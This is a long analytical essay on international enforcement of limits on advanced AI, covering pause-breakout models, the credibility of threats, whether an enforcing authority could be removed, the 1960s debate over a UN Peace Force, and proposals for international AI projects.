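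Breakout time also shrinks while everyone obeys the pause. Gan considers a leading state that has paused and a follower, six months behind, that secretly carries on. The follower needs about 12 months to catch up, longer than its six-month lag, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But the follower's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. If it waits a year before it cheats, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. A follower that had as many chips as the leader and made all its progress through its own research would need 4.4 months, even if it cheated as soon as the pause began.

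As the time available shrinks, the two states must pay for more intensive monitoring, until it costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader takes two months to respond after detecting cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to at least 31.8 months. If the cost doubles, the states never agree to pause.

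The dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumptions that chip stocks double in power every six months and that a temporary lead is decisive. If only the first state to finish counted as the winner, the follower in the main example would gain nothing decisive by cheating, because the leader would still finish first after restarting. The direction of the effect depends less on these assumptions. An authority could slow the effect by limiting chip production, but better algorithms would continue to shorten the race.

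### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A threat also has to be worth carrying out. In Gan's model, the leader threatens to restart its own programme if it catches the follower cheating, but it will do so only if the strategic position it recovers outweighs the extra expense and the extra risk of catastrophe. In his main example it does, by 1.2 to 0.8. When Gan gives the race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader prefers to let the follower go ahead, so the threat is not credible. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

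A threat to join a race thus becomes less credible as the race gets more dangerous, while a threat to stop the racer should become more credible, because the enforcer has more to lose by letting it continue. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website relies on this when it argues that a coalition of great powers, convinced that their own survival was at stake, could deter a leader who did not believe in the danger. But stopping a racer may also become more dangerous, and could lead to nuclear war if the racer has nuclear weapons.

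Even when each enforcer would gain by acting, it would rather another state acted instead. Suppose that n states would each gain b if someone stopped the defector, and that a state loses k by acting, where k is less than b. A state that acts gets b − k, while one that waits gets b unless all the others wait too. If each state waits with probability x, the two choices are equally good when xⁿ⁻¹ = k/b, and the chance that nobody acts is xⁿ. If k is half of b, nobody acts 25 per cent of the time with two enforcers and 46 per cent of the time with ten. Both figures exceed the one-in-six chance that was enough to tempt the state at the start of this section, even if enforcement always works when a state tries it.

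Real enforcers are not identical, and the state with the most at stake often acts first. Roberts found that the others may then stay out. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. Superintelligence might be different, because a system that escaped control would endanger every country. But a government that does not believe in this danger will probably take little interest in violations by a distant state.

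Reluctant states can also dispute the evidence. Many American allies rejected the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" charge that Moscow and its partners were waging chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and never persuaded its critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts suspects that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. They could easily dispute evidence about AI, since a satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what it is training.

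An article in War on the Rocks on the verification of AI limits proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. This would speed up the decision, and if the agreement also named the state that had to act, states could no longer each wait for another to do so. The named state would still have to judge at the time that acting was in its interest, and naming it would not help if it were the one that committed the breach.

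## The argument that the power to enforce is the power to resist removal

Suppose that an authority can detect violations in time and is willing to act on them, so that it really could stop any state from racing. Critics suspect that nobody could then remove it. Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. To stop any race, the authority must be able to defeat every state or coalition that is able to race.
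2. The states and coalitions that could remove the authority are among those able to race.
3. Therefore the authority can defeat anyone who tries to remove it.

The conclusion concerns overthrow, but exit and dismissal too would then work only with the authority's permission.

Some writers on AI have made looser versions of this argument. Nora Belrose wrote in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that strong limits on AI would in effect require a world government. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, he points out that global regulators have mostly been able to scold or nudge countries, but not force them. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), favours restraint but shares some of this worry. He thinks an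 international regime would have to outweigh extreme commercial and geopolitical incentives, including those of great powers, and he expects it to bring unprecedented risks of abuse. His claim about risk is easier to defend than the claim that nobody could remove such a regime.

### Hobbes, Kant and Weingast

The general argument is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that people escape a war of all against all only by giving their combined strength to one ruler or assembly. Promises alone will not protect them, he argued, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". How much strength is enough depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear", and it suffices once the enemy no longer sees odds good enough to attack. An AI authority's strength would have to be compared with that of the strongest state or coalition that might race.

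Hobbes accepted that nobody could lawfully remove such a ruler. If some subjects say the ruler has broken the terms of its rule and others deny it, no judge can decide between them, and they are back to settling the matter by force. Limiting the ruler would require a greater power, which would itself be unlimited. By this reasoning, an armed council able to overrule a global AI authority would be the real authority, and states would have to ask how they could remove the council. Hobbes accepted unlimited power because he thought the alternative, perpetual war, was much worse.

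Hobbes's argument has a gap, however. The ruler acts with "the strength of them all", so its power consists of what its subjects supply. Hobbes argues at length that they have no right to take that power back, but they may still be able to.

In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on peace, Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states, even with the danger of war between them, to a merger that would end in a universal monarchy. He thought laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so this monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. His prediction of collapse may apply less to an AI authority, which would have a narrow task and could watch distant data centres by satellite.

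Kant wanted peace to rest on a balance among vigorous states. He was more hopeful about central power within a single state, writing that even a race of intelligent devils could design a constitution that kept their selfish aims in check against one another. If something similar is possible among states, how force is arranged may matter as much as how much of it there is.

Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, applied the same problem to markets. A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. He argued that England and the United States had solved this problem through limited government, and federalism in particular, which protected their markets. A Hoover Institution article on the same dilemma adds that no well-developed market system has existed outside a well-developed political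 system. In every rich market economy, therefore, the government takes far less than it could. This is good evidence that strong enforcers can behave well, but weaker evidence that people could remove one that stopped behaving well.

### Nine states and a standing force

A made-up example shows when the argument works. Nine states have a total strength of 100: one has 30, one has 25, two have 10 each, and five have 5 each. Allies combine their strengths, the stronger side always wins, and every state knows all the strengths.

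The authority could have a standing force that it owns and commands itself. If the worst danger is that the largest state races alone, this force must exceed that state's 30. A force of 40 could stop any single state, but the other eight, with 70 between them, could still overthrow the authority. Even the seven smallest, with 45, could do so. The authority needs to defeat only the coalitions that might actually race, whereas premise 1 requires it to defeat every coalition able to race.

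Removal is harder if the two largest states might race together. Together they have 55, so the authority's force must exceed 55, and the other seven states cannot remove it with their 45. They would need help from one of the two largest, which would bring them to 70 or 75. Removal would then depend on a state the authority was set up to restrain. If the force exceeded 75, help from only one of the two would not be enough.

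More generally, let D be the strength of the strongest coalition that might race, as a percentage of all strength. The force must exceed D to stop that coalition, and must stay below 100 − D so that everybody else can remove the authority. It can do both only when D is less than 50. If one state had more than half of all strength, no standing force could both stop it and remain removable by the others.

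A defender of the argument can reply that D has no natural limit, because an out-of-control superintelligence would be just as dangerous if most governments had approved of building it. If the authority has to be able to stop all nine states from racing together, its force must exceed 100, nobody can remove it, and the argument is sound. But an authority that can overrule all the world's governments is no longer enforcing an agreement between them. Founders have to decide whether they want protection against only a reckless minority or also against a reckless majority, and the authority can be removable only if they choose the first.

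The two largest states are more likely to race against each other than as partners. Rivals have little reason to defend each other's data centres, so a force of 40 might stop them one after the other. But each would refuse to be stopped first, in case the other finished in the meantime. A credible promise to stop both might satisfy them if each is racing only because it expects the other to. If each would race regardless, they might join forces against the authority and resume their rivalry afterwards.

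The range from 30 to 70 is also too wide, because it assumes that the largest state stays neutral while the other eight attack the authority. If the largest state sides with the authority, a force of 45 becomes 75 and the eight lose. The authority remains removable in that case only if its own force is smaller than 40. The authority can also try to break up the coalition, as in the game with two blocs described earlier. Even if the largest state is neutral, a force of 60 survives if the authority can persuade states worth 10 to stay out, while a force of 40 survives only if it can keep out states worth 30.

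### When members lend the force

Now suppose that the authority owns no force and relies on contributed force, which its members own, lend and can withdraw. If the largest state races alone, its force of 30 faces up to 70 from the others. If the other eight states want to remove the authority, they withdraw their 70 and face at most 30. But if the two largest states race together, their combined 55 faces at most 45, and nobody can stop them.

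If every state takes a side, the side with more than half of the total strength wins, whether it is enforcing the limit or ending the authority. This has a practical advantage over a standing force, because the founders do not need to guess a size for the force that will stay right as states grow or decline. But the authority can never stop a coalition with more than half of the total strength.

An authority can do better by owning some of its force and borrowing the rest. Suppose it owns a force of 20. The two largest states, with 55, now face 65, which is the authority's 20 plus the other seven states' 45. The eight smaller states can still remove the authority, because their 70 exceeds the combined 50 of the authority and the largest state. When every state takes a side, a standing force of 20 works like a rule requiring a 60 per cent majority, because a coalition needs more than 60 either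 to race or to remove the authority.

| Who challenges the authority | Owns 40 | Owns 60 | Borrows everything | Owns 20, borrows the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest state races (30) | Authority wins | Authority wins | Authority wins, 70 to 30 | Authority wins, 90 to 30 |
| Two largest race together (55) | Authority loses | Authority wins | Authority loses, 45 to 55 | Authority wins, 65 to 55 |
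| Eight smaller states try to remove it (70) | Authority loses | Authority loses | Authority loses, 30 to 70 | Authority loses, 50 to 70 |
| Seven smallest states try to remove it (45) | Authority loses | Authority wins | Authority wins, 55 to 45 | Authority wins, 75 to 45 |

In the first two columns of results, the remaining states stay neutral. In the other two, they all support the authority.

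The margins in the table depend on how much force members lend. To stop the largest state using borrowed force alone, the others must commit more than 30 of their combined strength of 70, or about 43 per cent. Stopping the second largest takes more than a third of the others' strength, and stopping one of the smallest takes little more than 5 per cent. Since each state would rather another did the enforcing, borrowed force will tend to work against weak states and fail against strong ones. The mixture has the same weakness. If one state of strength 10 withholds its force, the authority's strength against the two largest falls from 65 to 55 and it loses its advantage.

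Hobbes objected to such arrangements on the grounds that people who follow their own judgements about how to use their strength get in one another's way, and that an alliance formed for one war falls apart when its members no longer share an enemy. Marshall's *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965) argues that a force no state can challenge cannot depend on facilities that states may withhold. That is correct, but a removable authority must be open to challenge by some coalition. It needs enough dependable force to stop the challengers it was created to stop, and its members can aim for this without making it unchallengeable.

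### Stopping a state without defeating it

The nine-state example treats strength as a single quantity. But an authority does not have to win a war against a state to stop it from racing. Withholding chips or disabling a few large buildings may be enough. The argument uses "defeat" in two senses. In premise 1 it need only mean preventing a state from finishing its AI, but in the conclusion it means overcoming a state that wants to remove the authority. An authority that controlled the supply of chips might be able to prevent a country from finishing its AI even if that country's army could quickly occupy the authority's headquarters.

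Governments could widen this gap deliberately. Carlsmith suggests they might build approved data centres in places that are vulnerable to attack if an agreement breaks down. Suppose a strength of 5 could destroy such a site, even if the state that owns it has a strength of 30. A small force could then stop this state from racing without being able to conquer it, and most coalitions could still overthrow the authority.

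Defenders of the argument have a good answer to this. A state with a force of 30 would probably not let a force of 5 destroy its data centre. It could retaliate, or it could occupy the authority's headquarters first and race afterwards. The authority would therefore need general military power to protect its AI-specific power, and it could use that military power to resist removal.

The authority may still be able to restrain a single state without being able to resist removal by a coalition. A state that occupies the headquarters does not gain the chips that the authority withheld, as long as the factories are elsewhere and their owners still refuse to supply it. A coalition that wants to remove the authority may need only to stop obeying and funding it. The members could also keep the military power themselves and lend it when the authority needs protection. A lone defector would then face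 the other members' armies as well as the loss of its chips, while a large coalition could end the arrangement by declining to protect the authority.

Premise 2 also becomes doubtful once AI strength is separate from military strength. Suppose only the two largest of the nine states have the industry to race. The other seven cannot race, but their combined strength of 45 is enough to remove a force of 40. The actual situation is somewhat similar. *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* notes that some advocates see only Chinese and American firms as large enough to need regulation, although armies and wealth are spread over many more countries. That makes the power to remove an authority easier to separate from the power to race. It also means the two states an authority most needs to stop have most of the strength that matters for AI.

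This separation may not last. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over four years, with a plausible range of three to thirty times. As costs fall, more countries will be able to race, eventually including the states able to remove the authority, as premise 2 requires.

As AI came to need less computing power, the authority's power would also become less specific to AI. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause that limited research and computing power, but thinks it could still defeat a pause lasting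 decades. Hanson fears that an authority that kept up with this progress might eventually oversee most software and hardware. A body that could switch off most of a country's computers would have power over its banks, hospitals and army, so it could punish states for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Telling a defector from a legitimate remover

Splitting up force and power allows one coalition to remove an authority while a different coalition remains unable to race. But any coalition that can overthrow the authority could race afterwards. To prevent this while remaining removable by that coalition, the authority would have to base its response on the coalition's purpose, yielding to states that objected to the authority's conduct and resisting those that wanted to build superintelligence.

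Its officials might get this wrong even if they were honest. Suppose that yielding to a defector does 100 units of harm and resisting a legitimate remover does 10. To do the least harm on average, the officials should yield only when they are at least 91 per cent sure that a challenge is legitimate (100/110). Suppose also that one challenge in ten is legitimate and that the officials judge nine out of ten challenges of each kind correctly. Out of 100 challenges, they will recognise 9 of the 10 legitimate ones but mistake 9 of the 90 defectors for legitimate removers. Only half of the challenges that look legitimate will be legitimate, so the officials will resist every challenge. They would have to judge about 99 challenges in 100 correctly before it made sense to yield to any.

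The figures are invented, but an authority run by conscientious people who fear superintelligence could be as hard to remove as one run by tyrants. The threshold depends heavily on how bad the two mistakes are. If misrule by an authority that nobody can remove were as harmful as letting a defector go ahead, officials would need to be only 50 per cent sure. Carlsmith doubts that people who worry about losing control of AI can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarianism, and that doubt would support a threshold below 91 per cent. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody will want a higher one.

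A coalition can make its purpose easier to judge by keeping its members' large data centres shut, and letting inspectors check them, while it dismantles the authority. Its members would then give up the chance to train a model, which is what a defector wants most. States that remove the authority over its conduct can accept this condition much more easily than states in a hurry to train. However, both sides must trust the inspectors, and the authority may employ all the experienced ones. If the coalition dismissed them with the rest of the staff, it would lose its best evidence of good faith.

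The authority's judgement need not be final, since it acts through people who can judge for themselves. David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, because they far outnumber their rulers. He thought rulers had only opinion to support them, even in military despotisms. An emperor might coerce his unarmed subjects, but he had to persuade his guards to do it. A global AI authority would likewise depend on soldiers, inspectors and technicians, most of them from its member states. If they thought a removal legitimate, an authority with a standing force of 60 on paper might be able to use hardly any of it.

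Research on national armies supports part of this reply. An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can betray a dictator by refusing to fight a popular uprising or a rebellion. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the old one. If the officers of an authority's force expected a successor to employ them, they might stand aside for a coalition trying to remove the authority. They might also stand aside when a powerful defector broke the limit, so founders cannot treat the officers' independence purely as a safeguard.

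*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models an army that, if disloyal, must defeat both the government and the state's outside enemy. In the model, strong outside threats therefore make the army more loyal, contrary to the usual belief that they force rulers to accept a greater danger from their own soldiers. If this carries over to an AI authority, its force would be least likely to turn on the members while powerful defectors still threatened them all. It would become more dangerous after it had succeeded and the threat had faded. Members therefore have a reason to reduce the force as the danger falls, just when they may be paying less attention to it.

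Hume's reply is the best answer to the claim that an enforcer's strength puts it beyond removal, but it assumes that the enforcer needs guards who have their own opinions. An authority with its own advanced AI might not need such guards. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes it as plausible that the first project to reach superintelligence could rapidly build an army.

Even without such AI, an authority's strength can grow through enforcement that everyone approves of. Suppose it has its own force of 45 and defeats the largest of the nine states, which has a strength of 30 and really was racing. If the authority keeps that state's chips and weapons, its strength rises to 75. The other eight states have 70 between them, so they can no longer remove it, although they could have the day before. If it destroys what it captures, it stays at 45 and they can still remove it.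 If it hands the captured strength to the other members, they must be careful about who receives it, because giving all 30 to the second largest state would bring that state to 55, more than the authority could stop.

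## The 1960s debate on a world force that no state could challenge

In the early 1960s the United States proposed an international force that no state could resist. President Kennedy presented the idea to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 1961 as part of a programme for disarming every country, and the US Department of State's *Freedom From War* (1961) set it out for the public. In April 1962 American negotiators brought a fuller version, in the form of an outline treaty, to an eighteen-nation conference in Geneva. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) prints the outline in full. Under the plan, states would give up their armies in three stages while a UN Peace Force grew to take over their role. Governments never adopted it, but it led several prominent scholars to ask who could control such a force.

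### Three stages of disarmament

The table shows where the outline would have left states at the end of each stage.

| | Stage I | Stage II | Stage III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 3 years | 3 years | To be agreed |
| Members needed at the start | The US, the Soviet Union and some others | All militarily significant states | All states with armed forces |
| Major weapons left | 70% | 35% | Only those for internal order |
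| US and Soviet troops | 2.1 million each | 1.05 million each | Only those for internal order |
| Nuclear weapons | No new material for them | Smaller stocks | None |
| UN Peace Force | Planned | Founded and growing | Beyond challenge by any state |

After Stage III a state would keep only the forces and non-nuclear weapons it needed to maintain order and protect its citizens. It would also have to supply soldiers to the Peace Force. Inspectors from a new International Disarmament Organization could go anywhere, and no government could veto a visit. Under one suggested method, each state would divide its territory into zones and declare the total arms in each, and other states would then choose zones for inspection. Inspectors would have covered every zone by the end of Stage III.

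According to the outline, the Peace Force would grow until "no state could challenge it". The outline's objectives go further and call for a UN able to "deter or suppress any threat or use of arms", which would include a threat from several states together. In the nine-state example of the previous section, a force must exceed 30 to beat the largest state and 100 to beat all nine. But disarmament would lower both figures. If each state kept a tenth of its strength for police work, the nine would have 10 between them, and a force of 11 could defeat them all. A force that nobody could remove could therefore be quite small, and states that wanted to remove it would first have to rearm while inspectors watched.

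Governments would have had a chance to stop before that point. At the end of each stage, any great power on the disarmament organization's council could declare that others had not met the conditions. This would delay the next stage by up to three months, and then the UN Security Council would decide. Since its permanent members can veto decisions, any of them could probably have halted the process before Stage III. The Americans soon revised these rules, and the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962) includes an amendment on how to move between stages.

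But once Stage III was complete, the obligations would continue. The outline provides for amendments and a conference to revise the treaty, but it includes no right of withdrawal, and its declared aim is a "permanent state" of disarmament. States could have stopped the transfer of power while it was under way, but they would have had no agreed way to reverse it afterward.

### World government without the name

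Lincoln Bloomfield, an American political scientist, gathered responses to the plan in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. His *Foreword* (1963) traces the idea of the force to Christian Herter, Secretary of State in 1960, who had argued that general disarmament required a world authority with its own military power. Bloomfield called this "limited world government (without labeling it that)" and suspected that officials had not fully understood what they were proposing. They had not worked out who would serve in the force, who would command it, or where it would be based, which would affect how easily a single nation could seize it.

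The outline left all these matters to an agreement that states would negotiate during Stage I, so the two superpowers would have begun destroying almost a third of their major weapons before anyone knew who would command the force meant to replace those weapons.

Bloomfield also wrote, in *International Force in a Disarming—but Revolutionary—World* (1963), that general disarmament plans, like weapons of mass destruction, "supply excessive solutions to problems". Their planners had pictured a deliberate violation by a superpower and neglected minor disorders and enemies who were hard to identify. Planners of an AI authority could make the same mistake if they picture only a great power rushing to build superintelligence. Many disputes might concern a laboratory slightly over a limit, and a threat of overwhelming force would be hard to believe in such a case.

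In *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (1963), Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, gives two requirements for any police force. It must be reliable, meaning that it is loyal to the political authorities and shares their ideas of law and justice. It must also be effective, meaning that it is strong enough relative to the part of the population likely to break the law.

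His test of effectiveness is more modest than the outline's, because a police force does not have to be able to defeat everyone at once. An authority that only has to defeat a minority can stay removable, as the nine-state example showed. Reliability is harder to reconcile with removability, because soldiers loyal to an authority's leaders will protect them from legitimate removal as well as from defectors. If members are to be able to dismiss those leaders, the soldiers must put the authority's rules, including those on dismissal, above the people who give them orders.

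In *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (1963), Stanley Hoffmann asked the more practical question of which international forces could exist in a world of sovereign states. He did not expect ambitious formal agreements to succeed until that world began to change radically. He agreed with supporters of arms control that great powers needed it to keep their relations moderate, but thought formal measures would probably have to wait until the Cold War ended. If he was right, states could agree on a powerful authority only after the rivalry that made them want one had eased.

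Hoffmann also took up the political scientist Inis Claude's point that a world government facing rebels would be like a national government facing a minority, rather than a policeman facing one criminal. Enforcement against a large state might therefore look like civil war. Hoffmann did not expect the enforcers to be impartial either, and he found it hard to imagine the United States supporting an expedition against one of its allies.

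He saw one advantage in informal restraint, which is that violations are less likely to cause a crisis. Breaking a law is like breaking a plate-glass window, where the noise brings the police. Breaking an informal understanding is like throwing a rock across an open field, which attracts less attention. With superintelligence, conspicuous violations would be useful because other states need to know at once that someone has broken the limit, but those states would have to accept more crises.

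### Schelling on strategy and location

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the strategist Thomas Schelling tried to work out how such a force would operate. He warned against expecting an ideal strategy, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. He left open who would be in charge. He suggested that a distrustful political authority might even copy the Roman senate during Hannibal's invasion and appoint generals who commanded on alternate days.

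*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, Marshall's 1965 article mentioned in the previous section, reports two more of Schelling's ideas. He held that any force that was more than a symbol would need a strategy, with purposes and missions built into its organisation. States would struggle over that strategy because it would shape world politics. For instance, a force that planned to bomb forbidden factories would need different equipment from one that planned to occupy them, and would frighten different states. Whoever chose the force's equipment would decide years in advance which states it could coerce.

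A world force's strategy might also be hard to discuss openly. Schelling observed that NATO could not acknowledge or plan for certain contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. NATO planned mostly against outsiders, but a world force would have to plan almost entirely for fighting its own members, who would sit on the bodies that approved the plans.

His other idea was to station the force inside the larger industrial countries, which Marshall found far more practical than putting it in remote places. The force would be close to the factories that could rearm a state, and in a disarmed world the host government would have only police to send against it. But where states still have armies, the host's army could overpower a small garrison of an AI authority beside an American or Chinese data centre. The garrison could raise the alarm and perhaps disable the machines, but it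 could not hold the site for long.

### Marshall's argument about facilities

Marshall wrote his article as part of a study for the agency that had published the outline. Some readers of his draft suggested softening the plan to protect states' autonomy. States could keep control of the factories, patents and contracts that matter for making war, provided they used them only as agents of the world community, to supply the Peace Force.

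Marshall replied that "agency is not the same as autonomy", and his reasoning runs as follows:

1. No state may be able to challenge the force.
2. A state that could cripple the force by withholding a factory or a vital material could challenge it.
3. So no state may be in a position to withhold these things.
4. A state that cannot withhold its factory has no real control over it, whatever the treaty calls the arrangement.

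The argument works for any supply that comes from one state, but not when several states can provide the same thing. Suppose the force needs 60 units of supplies a year and five states can each provide 20. The force still has enough if one or two states refuse, but if three refuse, only 40 units are left and it runs down. Each state can therefore be free to refuse without being able to cripple the force alone. But if one state provides 50 of the 100 units, the others can't meet the force's needs without it, and the authority must either compel that state or accept its veto. The United States and the Soviet Union were probably too dominant in military industry for Marshall's opponents to use this reply in 1965.

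AI chipmaking has even narrower chokepoints. If an authority needed new chips for its own work, Taiwan or the Netherlands could cripple it by withholding supplies, just as Marshall feared. By his reasoning, the authority would seek control of TSMC and ASML. Members that wanted to keep it removable would have good reason to resist this, or to develop more suppliers in other countries before allowing it.

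### Clark and Sohn's safeguards

Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, produced the most detailed design for a world force. Clark had advised Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, and in 1944 Stimson told Clark to "figure out a way to stop the next war and all future wars". Their book, *World Peace Through World Law*, proposed a UN force of 200,000 to 600,000 people, according to *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service* (Johnstone, 2020).

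Clark and Sohn tried to keep any nation from capturing the force. No more than 3 per cent of its members could come from any one state. Nobody from the twelve most populous states, which included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India, could serve in the top command, and the force could have no bases in those countries. Its main bases would be on easily defended islands or peninsulas, and Sohn suggested places such as Iceland, Malta and Zanzibar. To prevent "Caesar worship", he wanted a committee of five or seven people to command the force, preferably all from small nations and mostly from countries outside the two Cold War blocs.

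Marshall was scathing about all this. Barring the great powers from command and bases would turn the world's military geography upside down, he thought, and nobody had offered evidence that it could work. He also wondered at the concern for defensible islands, since the force was meant to be paramount. He had several objections to Sohn's committee:

- After disarmament it would no longer mean much to say that a country was outside the blocs.
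- Nobody had shown that people from such countries would be impartial.
- Small states might not have officers with enough experience for so difficult a command.
- Nothing in military experience showed that a committee could command well, or that it would prevent a general from seizing power.

Marshall also doubted that soldiers could be detached from their countries. He accused Clark and Sohn of assuming that soldiers everywhere have more in common with one another than with their own societies, which he compared to expecting a heart to have closer ties to another heart than to its own lungs. He argued that the French Foreign Legion was no counterexample, since it had French officers and rules, and many of its foreign recruits hoped for French citizenship. Even with these ties to France, desertion had been a constant problem.

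These are strong objections to the claim that the force would fight well and impartially, but they are weaker against the national quota. With a limit of 3 per cent, the force must have at least 34 nationalities, and it takes at least 17 of them to make a majority. So no state could capture the force through its own citizens, and no small group of states could disable it by persuading their citizens to go home. Soldiers can also stop cooperating without any state's help. Marshall observed that military history is full of units that mutinied or quietly ignored orders while the chain of command stayed intact on paper. This supports Hume's view that force depends on opinion.

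Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) revive the design in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*. They propose a standing force of 600,000 to 1.2 million volunteers and raise the limit on each nationality's share to 5 per cent, so that eleven nationalities could form a majority. To reduce the danger of seizure, they would divide the world into 11 to 20 regions, each with 5 to 10 per cent of the troops and arms. The force would start with weapons transferred from national arsenals and then normally make its own in UN factories.

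These factories would remove the weakness that Marshall identified, but members could no longer end the force by refusing to arm it. They would have to rely instead on a reformed General Assembly, which would approve the budget. The force could act only with the permission of the Assembly or its executive council, except in self-defence. If its commanders disobeyed, the members, having disarmed under the plan, would face an army with its own weapons industry. Lopez-Claros and colleagues reply that founders can and should develop checks against misuse, including an oversight body, but none of the checks they describe would enable members to defeat a disobedient force.

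### The Soviet alternative

Soviet writers did not want a world force that no state could challenge. A United Nations report lists a Soviet draft disarmament treaty that reached the Geneva conference a month before the American outline. At a conference of international lawyers in Helsinki in 1966, the jurist O. V. Bogdanov described how a disarmed world should keep order. Hazard's *Post-Disarmament International Law* (1967) recounts his report.

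Bogdanov rejected a standing world army. Under his plan, if a state tried to rearm, the others would first use non-military pressure and then, in very unusual cases, assemble a temporary force from their national police. The Security Council would have to approve, and its permanent members would keep their veto, so nobody could take military action against the Soviet Union or the United States without that country's consent. Bogdanov expected few violations because he thought disarmament would make governments less warlike.

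Hazard, an American specialist in Soviet law, agreed that a permanent army was dangerous for states without a veto. But he doubted that disarmament would change human nature so quickly, and pointed out that Soviet doctrine did not expect such a quick change at home. The doctrine held that the state must keep its instruments of compulsion until people had enough to live on and had learned self-discipline. He also reported a difficulty with borrowed troops. Countries that already contributed soldiers to the UN said privately that recruiting them was getting harder, especially when the UN could not pay.

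The American and Soviet designs had opposite faults. The Peace Force could have stopped a superpower from rearming, but its members might never have been able to remove it. Bogdanov's force would have withdrawn as soon as its members recalled it, but it could not have acted against the states best able to rearm.

### How an AI authority would differ

The Peace Force was to replace national armies. Most proposals for an AI authority would leave those armies in place and restrict one technology, as the 1946 plans for controlling atomic energy would have done. Such an authority would be easier to remove, because its members could resist it without first rearming. It would also find it harder to enforce its rules, since it might have to act against a country with nuclear weapons.

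An AI authority would also have less time. The first two stages of the American plan would have taken six years and left member states with 35 per cent of their major weapons. In Gan's main example of an AI pause, described earlier, the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Governments could not wait six years for a limit on AI to take full effect. But they could impose the limit at once and give the authority its means of coercion in stages. This would keep the best feature of the American plan, the chance to stop before the authority became too strong.

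The authority's task may not stay narrow even if it restricts only one technology. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted states to report every basic scientific discovery and every invention that might have military significance, even after complete disarmament. Expert groups would recommend controls where necessary. An AI authority would have a similar reason to ask for reports on better algorithms, since these reduce the number of chips a defector needs. It would then hold the most useful methods in the field, and members would have to prevent its staff or a thief from using them.

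The revived plan for a UN force contains a rule that would be risky if founders applied it to AI. When a state runs a forbidden installation, Lopez-Claros and colleagues would have the force occupy it, and destroy it only if nothing else would stop the violation. This is sensible for an arms factory, which the owner may be able to convert to peaceful use. But an authority that occupied a large data centre could use the working machines there to train advanced AI itself.

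## Authorities that only forbid and authorities that also build advanced AI

The authority that Scher and colleagues propose would only forbid, but some other proposals would have the authority build advanced AI from the start, without seizing anyone's data centres. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a project in which several governments jointly develop AGI and then superintelligence, and ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. MacAskill counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and more cheaply.

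Other proposals keep the two roles apart. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assigns inspection, non-proliferation and joint development to separate institutions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop AI together, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Such a project might become a strong competitor, but it could not stop anyone else from racing.

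### What a forbidding body needs

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how Scher and colleagues' limits on training, chips and research would work. States would track new chips to ensure they went only to monitored data centres. People could keep using existing AI. Each state would apply these measures on its own territory, and the other states would check that it had done so.

Under this plan the authority needs inspectors, records and access to buildings, but the data centres and the police stay with the states. It also has nothing to sell, so it depends on its members for money. If their economies and armies grow while its budget stays the same, it becomes weaker relative to them and has to ask for more, which gives them regular chances to refuse. Founders could still make a forbidding body hard to remove by giving it a large army, but its task does not itself make it stronger over time.

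A body that builds AI could grow stronger without anyone's permission. Take the nine states from the earlier example, with a total strength of 100, and an authority that owns a force of 20. Suppose its AI doubles the authority's strength every year and adds nothing to the members' strength. After one year the authority has 40, so together with the largest state it could match the other eight. After two years it has 80 and could defeat those eight without the largest state's help. About four months later it could defeat all nine.

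The doubling time is invented, and the result depends on who receives the gains. If the members got the same AI at the same time and their strength doubled too, the authority would be no harder to remove than on its first day. In Forethought's plan, members would receive a return on their investment, and non-members that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI. Both groups would grow richer, but the project would still decide what AI they could use.

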